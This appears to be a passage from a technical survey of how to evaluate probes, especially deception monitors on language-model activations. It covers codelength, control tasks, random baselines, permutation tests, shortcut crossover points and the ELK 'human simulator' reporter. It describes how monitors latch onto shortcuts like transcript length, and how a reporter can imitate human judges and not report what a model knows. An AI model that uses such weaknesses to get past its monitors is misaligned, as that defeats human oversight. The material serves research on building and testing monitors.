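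A small example shows how mutual information and V-information differ. Suppose a representation has two activations, each +1 or −1 at random, and a transcript is deceptive exactly when they differ. Together the activations determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But neither activation alone helps predict the label, and a linear probe can do no better than assign every transcript a 50% probability of being deceptive. The V-information is therefore 0 for linear probes and 1 bit for a small neural network. If a later layer multiplies the two activations and stores the product, the V-information for linear probes rises to 1 bit.

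So computation can increase V-information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the enemy's plans as the decrypted version, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear way.

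V-information still assumes that the reader already has the best function in the family. The receiver of an online code has to learn one from the labels. Each probe it trains belongs to V, so its expected loss on a new label is at least H_V(y | x). For linear probes on two-way labels, which can output any constant probability by setting all their weights to zero, this gives a chain of limits:

average saving per label ≤ I_V(x → y) ≤ I(y; x).

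The gap on the left is the extra codelength that comes from having to learn the predictor from data. V-information does not include this gap, which matters for monitors because deception labels are scarce.

### What the number describes

Codelength depends on the representation, the labels and the learning method. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* points out that two training algorithms will generally give different values on the same data. For instance, a high learning rate may give a lower final loss but a longer code, because the early predictions are worse. To compare two layers, a researcher therefore has to keep the training procedure fixed. Two teams will also get different codelengths from the same activations if one labels every false statement the model disbelieves and the other labels only attempts to mislead.

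A short code does not show which feature a trained monitor reads. The probe affects the online codelength only through the probabilities it gives to the encoded labels. If a rule based on length and a rule based on intent to mislead give the same probabilities on all of the labelled transcripts, they encode the labels in the same number of bits, even if they would disagree about a six-word lie. The total also combines the predictions of several probes. The early ones may rely on length and the later ones on something better, and the deployed monitor may have been trained with more labels or different regularisation than any of them. The excess description length paper states the same limit for its own measure, which tracks how much predictions improve and can't distinguish understanding from pattern matching or exploiting a statistical quirk.

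Rare cases hardly affect the total code length. In the same paper's analysis of a mixture of separate kinds of input, a rule that saves Δ bits per label on a fraction π of the inputs improves the average by about πΔ. If 2% of transcripts contain an unusual kind of lie, a rule that saves a full bit on each of them shortens a 1,024-label code by only about 20 bits. That saving could easily be hidden by the effects of shuffling and regularisation, even though the unusual lies may matter most.

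### Rankings that depend on the number of labels

The ranking of two representations can reverse as the data set grows. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an artificial task. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in a fixed, hidden set of positions is odd or even. One representation is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α, and the other is the raw string.

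With the noisy copy and α = 0.1, each label takes about 0.47 bits to encode, however many labels came before. With the raw string, d independent examples are enough to solve for the hidden rule. An ideal learner uses 1 bit for the label of each of those examples and none for the rest, or d bits in total. If d is 100, the codelength for n labels is about 0.47n bits with the noisy copy and, once n is large enough, about 100 bits with the raw string. The noisy copy gives the shorter code up to about 213 labels, and the raw string does after that.

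In real data, too, the representation with the shortest code can change with the number of labels. Whitney and colleagues compared representations of handwritten digits. With 60 labels, the shortest code came from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress the images and reconstruct them. This code was 24% shorter than the one from a network trained on photographs. With 31,936 labels, the photograph network's code was less than half as long as the autoencoder's. They also predicted parts of speech from the layers of ELMo, an early language model. The lowest layer had the shortest code with 461 labels, but with 474,838 labels the middle layer's code was 43% shorter than the lowest layer's. Many deception data sets are closer in size to the smaller sets in these comparisons, so the best layer for a few hundred labels may not be the best for a larger set.

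Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that don't depend on the size of the data set. Both require the researcher to choose a target loss ε that counts as solving the task. If ℓ(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i examples, the *surplus description length* is

SDL(ε) = Σ_i max(0, ℓ(i) − ε),

with i running to infinity. It counts only the bits above the target, so it stops growing once the probe is good enough. The *ε sample complexity* is simply the smallest number of examples with which the expected loss reaches ε. If the data run out before that, the researcher reports a lower bound. With 461 labels, no layer of ELMo reached the target of 0.1, so the correct conclusion was that there were too few labels to choose between them.

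With a target of 0.2 bits, the surplus description lengths in the 1,024-label example are 96 bits for Probe A, 253 for Probe B and 58 for the length probe. The sample complexities are 256, 512 and 128, respectively. Both measures rank the probes in the same order as before, with the shortcut, the length probe, still first. They correct only the dependence on data set size.

They also make the result depend on ε, the target loss. In the parity task, a target of 0.5 bits favours the noisy copy, which meets it from the start, but the noisy copy can never meet a target of 0.4. The researcher does now have to choose the target openly. Whitney and colleagues suggest basing it on the requirements of the application or, for benchmarks, on the loss of a large model trained on the raw data.

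*Excess description length* does not require a target loss. It is the model's share of the code length, calculated from the learning curve, and was 137, 294 and 72 bits for the three probes. A researcher can compute it from any finite data set, but the result again depends on the size of the set. If the learner approaches the best attainable loss quickly enough, excess description length approaches the surplus description length with that loss as the target.

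### Averaging over probes

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, tackle a different problem, which is that a comparison between two representations may depend on the probe. They score each pair of representation and probe by its *Bayesian evidence*, the probability that the pair gave to the whole set of labels before seeing any of them:

p(y_1 … y_n | x_1 … x_n) = ∫ p(y_1 … y_n | x_1 … x_n, θ) p(θ) dθ.

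Here p(θ) is a prior over the probe's weights. A probe gives the true labels a low probability if it is too simple to fit them, or so flexible that it spreads its probability over many labellings. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength. By the chain rule, it equals the sum of −log2 p(y_i | earlier labels, inputs), which is the length of an online code that predicts each label by averaging over all plausible weights rather than using a single fitted probe.

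For each representation, Immer and colleagues search for the probe with the highest evidence, then use those probes to compare the representations. Across 28 tasks, the best probe was seldom linear when the task concerned single words or the links between them. Even linear probes overfitted unless the researchers regularised them properly. With suitable probes, fastText beat BERT at predicting tense and, in Turkish, on every word-level task.

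This makes comparisons between layers fairer. However, the evidence is the probability of a particular set of n labels, so the best representation can still change as n grows. Immer and colleagues also acknowledge that it makes no assumption about which features are spurious.

### When a learner gives up a shortcut

Although codelength can't identify the feature behind a monitor's predictions, it may help to predict which feature a learner will choose. Marty and colleagues treat a neural network as if it were looking for the shortest two-part description of its training labels. Each candidate rule p has a fixed model cost L(p), the bits needed to describe the rule. It also has an excess cost D(p), the average number of extra bits per label compared with a code that makes perfect use of the input. For N labels, the expected total is

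L(p) + N × D(p) + N × H(y | x).

The last term is the same for every rule, so only the first two affect the choice. With few labels, the bits needed to describe the rule dominate, and the simplest rule gives the shortest total code. As N grows, so does the number of bits needed to encode each rule's prediction errors.

Now suppose there is a cheap shortcut and a robust rule that costs more to describe but predicts better. They tie when

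L_robust + N × D_robust = L_shortcut + N × D_shortcut.

Rearranging gives the crossover point:

N* = (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust).

If the robust rule has a model code length of 600 bits and an excess code length of 0.05 bits per label, while the shortcut has 100 bits and 0.30 bits per label, then N* = (600 − 100) / (0.30 − 0.05) = 2,000 labels.

| Labels | Shortcut: 100 + 0.30N | Robust rule: 600 + 0.05N |
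|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 650 |
| 2,000 | 700 | 700 |
| 4,000 | 1,300 | 800 |

The better the shortcut predicts the training labels, the more labels the learner needs before it switches to the robust rule. If the shortcut's excess code length per label is 0.10 instead of 0.30, the crossover moves to 10,000 labels. If the shortcut predicts at least as well as the robust rule, the learner never switches. In the invented data set where every lie is longer than every honest reply, for example, another million transcripts of the same kind would not make the learner stop using length.

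Changing the data can produce a crossover when adding more of the same data can't. If new transcripts are chosen so that the length rule is wrong 5% of the time, its excess code length rises to at least 0.29 bits per label. With the model code lengths given above, the crossover then comes at about 2,100 labels. Marty and colleagues say more generally that more varied training environments make the switch happen earlier.

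More data can also make a monitor less reliable. Suppose the transcripts come from several sources, each with its own wording habits and its own relationship between some surface feature and lying. A learner could memorise how to recognise each source and apply the right surface rule for it. This combined rule would take many bits to describe but might predict the training labels better than the robust rule, especially if the robust feature is noisy. If it does, the learner will switch to it given enough labels, and the monitor will then be unreliable on transcripts from a new source.

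If the source-based rule takes 3,000 bits to encode and adds no excess bits per label, its total code becomes shorter than the robust rule's after (3,000 − 600) / 0.05 = 48,000 labels. The robust rule then gives the shortest code between 2,000 and 48,000 labels. But if the sources are easy enough to recognise that the source-based rule takes fewer than 700 bits to encode, the robust rule never gives the shortest code.

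### The coloured-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on small images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell whether a digit was below 5 or at least 5, and the digit's shape was the robust feature. Each digit was also red or green, and the relationship between colour and label depended on which of two environments the image came from. In some experiments, a pattern of black and white pixels along the right-hand edge served as a watermark identifying the environment. Each environment had its own bank of patterns, so a network had to memorise all the patterns to make full use of the watermark.

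To test the switch away from a shortcut, the researchers put 25% of the images in one environment and 75% in the other and left out the watermarks. A rule based on colour was right three times out of four, while shape always predicted the label. To test the switch away from the robust feature, they used equal numbers of images from each environment, so colour alone was useless. They also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. But the colours followed the flipped labels, so a model that used both the watermark and the colour could predict every label. Each environment had 50 watermark patterns.

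They estimated the code length of the model for each feature separately, using the networks' learning curves on training sets in which all the other features were shuffled. They measured the code length of the predictions on the original distribution. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, since a network can use a crude version of a feature before it learns the full version. For each N, they predicted that networks would use the feature with the lowest total code length, and would switch features where a different one became lowest.

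Then they trained ordinary networks on the full images and tested which features the networks used. They shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell. A switch occurred when the drop for one feature overtook the drop for another.

The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. With the watermarks, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as the networks learned the patterns. Making colour less reliable caused the switch from colour to shape to happen with less data, and adding more watermark patterns meant that the switch from shape to watermarks took more data. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The predictions were also close to the observed values, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee, because it would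 be just as high if every prediction were too large by the same factor.

The theory differed from real networks mainly in how suddenly the change happened. It predicts a clean switch from one rule to another, but real networks changed gradually and used a mixture of features around the crossover. In the theory, each candidate rule uses separate features, but Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks have many partly useful features that interact.

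This is good evidence that codelength can predict reliance on a shortcut when researchers already know the candidate features and can isolate each one. That condition is hard to meet for a deception monitor. Estimating the model cost of deception itself would require transcripts in which neither length, wording nor any other shortcut predicted the label, and researchers who had enough of those could train the monitor on them. The experiments also used small networks that learned from pixels, whereas a probe on a language model starts from activations that may already make deception easy to read. That would lower L_robust and make the crossover happen earlier. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining has this effect, but they did not test it.

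### Translating knowledge or imitating a judge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) discusses an older version of the hope that simplicity will favour the right rule. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor works out what the cameras will show after a given sequence of actions. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the footage can look fine when the diamond is gone. The predictor's internal state would still have to reflect the theft to predict the footage correctly.

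The goal is to train a *reporter*, which reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Humans label its training data by watching footage of cases simple enough for them to judge. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, while the *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. Their answers differ only when something happens that would fool a person.

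Better labels rule out some reporters that imitate humans, but not all of them. Suppose a human operator tampers with the vault on purpose and supplies the labels, including some that an ordinary observer would get wrong. Training on these labels penalises a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that simulates a more careful human, one who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of, still fits all the labels. Giving the humans AI assistants improves the labels further, but a reporter could still imitate the best account humans can understand and miss anything beyond it. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the training method needs some built-in preference for the direct translator.

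A complexity penalty is an obvious way to try to select a reporter that looks up the diamond's location in the predictor over one that simulates a person. When the labels are perfect, the two reporters have the same excess cost in the crossover formula, so N drops out and the choice depends only on their model costs. The argument for the penalty is that if the predictor already tracks what is at every position in the room, a short rule can look up where the diamond is, whereas simulating a person requires describing how people draw conclusions from video.

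The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are very different from ours. The translator then needs a long dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, and the dictionary may grow as the predictor becomes more capable. The length of the simulator depends mostly on how humans reason, which doesn't change as the predictor improves. The simulator could be shorter still if the predictor already contains a model of human beliefs that the simulator can use. A penalty on complexity would then favour the simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

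One reply is to penalise computing time instead, since simulating a person's reasoning should take longer than looking up an answer. But a quick approximation of human judgement may fit the labels well enough, and a complicated translation may be slow. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties and judge none sufficient. However, they reject a method if it fails in even one plausible scenario, and they think it quite possible that a reporter trained in the simple way would be honest. Their argument therefore shows that simplicity doesn't guarantee a translator, but not how often it would produce one.

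Mistakes in the labels further favour the human simulator, which can predict the judge's mistakes, while a direct translator needs extra bits to encode each one. If 1% of labels are wrong in a way that only the simulator can predict, the translator needs at least 0.08 extra bits per label. Even if the translator's model takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe, the simulator has the shorter total code after about 12,000 labels. As in the coloured-digit result, more data leads the learner away from the rule that the researchers wanted.

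A version of this problem arises for deception monitors whenever researchers infer a model's beliefs from the context. For example, a probe trained on examples of knowing falsehoods from Hollinsworth and colleagues could learn to detect that a statement contradicts a tool's report, rather than that the model believes the statement is false. Which of the two has the shorter code depends on how the model represents them, so researchers can only find out by measuring real activations.

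## Experiments with random labels and untrained networks

The clearest cases where description length works better than accuracy come from research on grammar in 2019 and 2020. The researchers were worried about memorisation, because a flexible probe can learn a label for each word, and its high accuracy is then weak evidence about the underlying language model.

### Control tasks and selectivity

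Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a *control task*, which a probe can solve only by memorising. They started from part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" gets the tag for past-tense verbs, it keeps that tag wherever it occurs.

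The design depends on each word keeping the same tag. If every occurrence of "dog" had a fresh random tag, no probe could beat chance on held-out text, however flexible it was. With fixed tags, a probe that identifies words and memorises their tags also does well on held-out text, because most of the words there appeared in training, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't detect this kind of memorisation.

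*Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first contextual layer. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the second could have learned nearly any assignment of tags to words.

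"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" recommends choosing probes with high selectivity as well as high accuracy, which takes some searching. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity.

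A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that read the same word vectors. But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and only 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the untrained network, so the probe can rely on it more there.

### Codelength on random labels

In 2020, Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment using description length. They deliberately chose a low-selectivity probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and trained it on about 950,000 labelled words.

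| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, yet the random tags took 75% more bits to send. Layer 0 gives each word the same vector in every sentence, so a probe can't distinguish "love" as a noun from "love" as a verb, which limits its accuracy on real tags. Each word always has the same random tag, so a probe that has memorised the tags makes few mistakes. But it has to learn each word's tag separately, and until it has done so, its predictions are poor and use a lot of bits.

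The variational code showed the same pattern. At layer 0, it needed 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Training also pruned the probes to very different sizes. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 units in its first hidden layer and 35 in its second, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang had to search by hand for a suitably small probe, whereas here training determined the size.

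Voita and Titov then tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units in each. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the random tags in all but the two smallest probes, which were more accurate on the real tags. The online codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten settings, at 163 to 173 kilobits compared with 275 to 438 for the random tags.

This is a real success, but narrower than "wrong in eight of ten" suggests, because all eight failures came from layer 0. On layers 1 and 2, accuracy favoured the real tags in all ten settings. It is also debatable whether accuracy was wrong at layer 0, since the random tags are more predictable from a single word. Accuracy measures how well a trained probe predicts, whereas Voita and Titov wanted to know how hard the labels were to learn.

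Which tags have the shorter code at layer 0 probably also depends on the amount of text. Memorising a word's random tag adds bits mostly once, while the ambiguity of real tags adds bits at every occurrence. With the same vocabulary and enough text, the random tags should therefore have the shorter code. Whitney and colleagues found the same kind of reversal when they compared representations at different data set sizes.

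The random tags also compressed well in absolute terms. At layer 0 their online code was about 17 times shorter than the uniform code, partly because some tags are much more common than others and partly because words recur. The figure for real tags was about 30. Without that comparison, a researcher might conclude from the random-tag result that the representation encoded something important.

Codelength was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), but with another it was less accurate on layer 1 (97.38% against 97.48%). Layer 1 had a clearly shorter codelength with all five seeds.

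A stable ranking could still be wrong, and nobody knows independently of these measures which layer represents parts of speech better. Selectivity and codelength were designed for the same problem, but they give opposite results for the main comparison, between layers 1 and 2. Layer 2 scores better on selectivity because random tags are harder to learn there, while layer 1 scores better on codelength because real tags are easier to learn there.

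### Untrained networks

Another way to test a probe is to keep the real labels but train the probe on a language model with random weights. Probes often do surprisingly well on these untrained networks, because the activations still contain information about which words are in the input, and may contain some about neighbouring words.

Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones and compared this randomized model with the trained one on seven tasks. The table gives the layer 1 results, with the increases in errors calculated from the accuracies.

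| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Increase in errors | Increase in online codelength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 95% | 53% |
| Phrase types | 86.4% | 77.6% | 65% | 90% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 94.0% | 90.3% | 62% | 43% |
| Named entities | 95.0% | 93.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Semantic roles | 91.9% | 84.4% | 93% | 72% |
| Coreference | 92.9% | 90.7% | 31% | 27% |
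| Relations between nouns | 75.2% | 69.1% | 25% | 34% |

Accuracy gave the right order on every task in this experiment, although Voita and Titov present the codelengths as showing a large difference that accuracy obscures. The accuracy gaps look small mainly because both accuracies are close to 100%. Expressed as errors, the difference is about as large as in codelength, and larger for four of the seven tasks. This experiment therefore supports description length much less strongly than the one with random tags.

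The result was reversed in one case. For coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code on layer 2 was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8 kilobits). The online code and the standard probe's accuracy both favoured the trained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using randomised networks as a formal baseline, so that a finding counts only if it is stronger in the trained network than in randomised copies. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. In the AI version, researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights, and a simple probe still predicted their sentiment better than chance.

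Truth probes can pass such a test easily. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), researchers trained four kinds of probe to separate true from false statements using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained weights and between 0.50 and 0.58 with random weights. So the probes couldn't have learned the distinction by themselves or from the information an untrained network preserves. This doesn't establish that the trained network represents truth, because training also teaches a model which statements are commonplace, and a probe could use that instead.

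### Objections and later use

The main objection to using description length here is that the test data may have been flawed. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 grammar data sets and found that many test items also appeared in the training data, always with the same label. A probe can label these items correctly by memorizing the training data. By their count, 97% of the test items in one standard part-of-speech set were repeats of this kind.

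They removed those items and compared trained and random versions of BERT using plain accuracy. On the remaining items, a probe with one hidden layer scored 84% on the trained model and 49% on the random one. The drops they report imply that the scores on the full test set were about 97% and 83%, so removing the items widened the gap from about 14 points to 35. They conclude that information-theoretic probes may not be necessary for this comparison.

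Their experiment supports this conclusion for most of the data sets. But when the task was to decide whether two words had a grammatical link, a linear probe did about equally well on trained and random networks, even after the filtering. Their random baseline was also weaker than Voita and Titov's, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra doubt, on theoretical grounds, that the model part of a linear probe's codelength can help to compare two representations. In the textbook approximation for large data sets, that part depends only on the numbers of parameters and labels. But the total codelength also includes the prediction errors, which do depend on the representation. The approximation also fails for a typical monitor, which has more parameters than training labels. Ray Choudhury and Kalra limit their argument to large data sets and say that it isn't a general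 criticism of description length.

Pimentel and colleagues criticise control tasks because the ideal solution to one is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They ask why memorisation should count against a probe when knowing a language involves memorising many words. This objection is reasonable for grammar but weaker for monitors, which have to work on conversations that nobody has labelled.

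A more practical difficulty is that control task scores depend on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), researchers trained a prompt to make the language model itself produce the tags. This method got 74.5% of random tags right, which by the usual reading made it the least selective probe in the study, but their other tests suggested it was the most selective. They concluded that the representation could be helping with the random task. The results from ELMo fit that explanation, since the same probe needed 302 kilobits for random tags on layer 0 and 717 on layer 2.

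The choice of control may not matter much in practice. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare a representation with a simplified version of itself, such as one that keeps only the identity of the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) tested both this method and random-label controls on English, French and Spanish, and found that they largely led to the same choice of probes.

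Both selectivity and codelength remain in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) used selectivity to track how 12 linguistic concepts became decodable as two language models trained. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported online codelength alongside accuracy, because accuracy alone doesn't show how much data a probe needed to recover a variable.

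In the closest recent replication, *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) used a time-series model instead of a language model. They fed sine waves to Amazon's Chronos-Bolt and trained probes to tell low frequencies from high ones. In the model's four decoder blocks, the online code for the true labels was a small fraction of the uniform code's length, while for random labels it was at least as long as the uniform code. This confirms that the measure doesn't find regularity where there is none. The experiment doesn't show an advantage over accuracy, because accuracy was nearly perfect in the same four blocks and closely followed the codelength elsewhere.

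### Shuffled labels

Many recent probe studies use a simpler check, the *permutation test*. The researcher shuffles the labels among the examples, trains and tests the probe again, and repeats this many times. The shuffled scores show what the procedure produces when activations and labels are unrelated. If b of the B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

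The test is useful for small data sets, where a decent score can be luck. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), for example, a probe on brain recordings separated two forms of dementia with an AUROC of 0.67. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.52 but varied so much that the p-value was 0.099.

A control task leaves a rule that a probe can memorise and reuse, whereas shuffling the labels normally leaves none. For a deception monitor, a control task would give each prompt a random label and apply it to every reply to that prompt. If the test set contained other replies to the same prompts, the probe's score would show how much it could gain by recognising the prompts. If each prompt appeared only once, the control score would stay near chance and selectivity would provide no information beyond accuracy.

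Shuffling the labels can't rule out that a probe relies on a spurious feature, because it breaks the link between the labels and every feature, spurious or not. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answers to medical questions were correct. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.77 with real labels and averaged 0.49 with shuffled ones. The paper concluded that the probe detected correctness and not "spurious structure in the hidden states". But if correct answers had tended to be shorter, a probe for length would also have fallen to chance with shuffled labels. The EEG researchers are more careful, and note that their shuffles don't test for every kind of leakage or confounding.

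*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) shows how much a test based on shuffling labels can miss. Llama-3.3-70B responded to 42 of 100 prompts with a clarifying question instead of an answer. A probe on its activations just before it responded predicted which prompts these were with a balanced accuracy of 0.87 (chance is 0.5). None of 200 shuffles did as well (p ≈ 0.005).

Jalal-Kamali then trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller Llama model that was given only the prompts and had produced none of the responses. This probe reached 0.72. The prompts that led to questions were more ambiguous, and any competent model can represent that ambiguity. More than half of the original probe's advantage over chance was therefore available from the prompts alone, which the permutation test could not show.

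*Excess Separability* (2026) combines a permutation test with a comparison of this kind to detect whether a model was trained on benchmark questions. The researchers subtract the score of a classifier that sees only nuisance features from the probe's score, take the largest difference across layers, and repeat the calculation with shuffled labels. This accounts for the luck of picking the best layer and for the nuisance features the researchers included.

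### Why a shortcut passes these tests

Random tags take many bits to send because they have no short description. A probe needs something like a table with an entry for every word. A shortcut, by contrast, is usually a simple rule that works on most of the training data, so it takes few bits to encode.

The length probe from the invented set of 1,024 transcripts would pass every test with random labels, since its code takes 195 bits and random labels would need about 1,024. It would also pass a selectivity check and a permutation test, because a length cut-off predicts the real labels well but predicts fresh random labels only at chance.

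Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". That is reasonable if the only alternative explanation is memorisation by the probe. But a monitor's results can have other explanations, and memorisation may not be the most pressing one, since most monitors are linear probes, which were the most selective kind in Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments.

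An untrained network is a somewhat better check on shortcuts than random labels, because its activations can still carry traces of length and wording. If a deception probe did as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, its labels could almost certainly be predicted from something superficial. But failing on the untrained network doesn't show that a probe detects deception. Recognising an instruction to lie, however it is phrased, takes a trained model, so a probe that detects only the instruction could fail there too.

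*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case that no comparison with random labels could resolve. Researchers often train truth probes in contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, then apply them where it is supposed to deceive. In the training contexts, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes. Labels for the true answer and the prescribed answer differ only when the task calls for a lie, so any codelength computed from the training examples is the same for a truth probe and a probe for the prescribed answer.

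## Experiments with known shortcuts in language models

Tests with random labels can't expose a shortcut, so some researchers plant one. They choose one feature the model should use and another to serve as the shortcut, measure a codelength for each, and check which one the model ends up using. The main experiments concern grammar and film reviews rather than deception, and most of the models date from 2018 and 2019.

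### Four kinds of example

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, started from the puzzle that BERT relies on a worse feature when a better one is available. When trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT tends to answer yes whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, it accepts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet a probe can read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, and word overlap gives the wrong answer in 10% of the training examples that contain it.

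Lovering and colleagues proposed that the feature a model uses depends on how easily it can learn each feature and how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut. They built tasks with a target feature t, which always determines the label, and a shortcut s. This gives four kinds of example. The invented deception transcripts can illustrate them, with length as the shortcut.

| Subset | Target (deception) | Shortcut (length) | Example |
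|---|---|---|---|
| both | present | present | a long lie |
| neither | absent | absent | a short honest reply |
| s-only | absent | present | a long honest reply |
| t-only | present | absent | a short lie |

The training data start as an equal mix of "both" and "neither", so either feature predicts every label. The researchers then mix in s-only examples as counter-evidence and vary their share, the *s-only rate*, from 0 to 50%. They never include t-only examples. A model's error on new s-only examples shows how much it relies on the shortcut, because the shortcut predicts the wrong label for them.

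Comparing two of the subsets isolates a feature. The codelength of the shortcut, L(s), is the number of bits needed to encode which examples are s-only and which are "neither". The codelength of the target, L(t), is measured the same way, using "both" and s-only examples. In their artificial data, the researchers could also measure L(t) by comparing t-only with "neither". The main measure is the ratio L(s)/L(t), which is above 1 when the target is easier to learn than the shortcut.

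Lovering and colleagues computed these codelengths by retraining the whole language model on each block of labels, so L(s) and L(t) measure how easily the model can learn a feature when all its weights can change. A monitor's probe, by contrast, has to work with frozen activations.

### How well the ratio predicted behaviour

The simplest experiment trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were s-only. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept using the shortcut even when much of the training data contradicted it.

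The order of difficulty is convincing, but the size of the second ratio is not, because the matching target took 398 kilobits for about 200,000 binary labels, about twice as many as the uniform code. Lovering and colleagues traced such cases to overfitting on the small early blocks.

For a more realistic test, they generated English sentences from templates and trained five models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The templates gave 20 pairs of target and shortcut features. In one pair, the target is agreement between verb and subject, and the shortcut is a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the shortcut.

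For each pair, they recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model was almost perfect on the test set. They calculated the rank correlation between this rate and the ratio. A negative correlation means models needed less counter-evidence when the target was relatively easy to learn. They repeated the analysis with a similar measure, the area under the validation loss curve.

| Model | Correlation, codelength ratio | Correlation, loss-area ratio |
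|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.81 |
| Recurrent network with GloVe word vectors | −0.58 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.56 |

When the target was easier to learn than the shortcut, the models tended to use the target even at an s-only rate of zero, where nothing in the training data favoured it. When the target was much harder to learn, they needed many counterexamples to the shortcut before they used the target. This fits Marty and colleagues' crossover formula, since every counterexample adds to the shortcut's description length.

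The result is good but not overwhelming. The 20 pairs are variations on three grammatical constructions, so they are not 20 independent tests. For RoBERTa, the codelength of the shortcut alone did about as well as the ratio, with a correlation of −0.73. The GloVe result depends heavily on the choice of measure. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues correlated the codelength ratio with the average test score instead, and got 0.79 for BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa but only 0.14 for the GloVe network. They also caution that they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. That would require making a feature easier to extract and testing whether the model then relied on it more.

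### The same test with reinforcement learning

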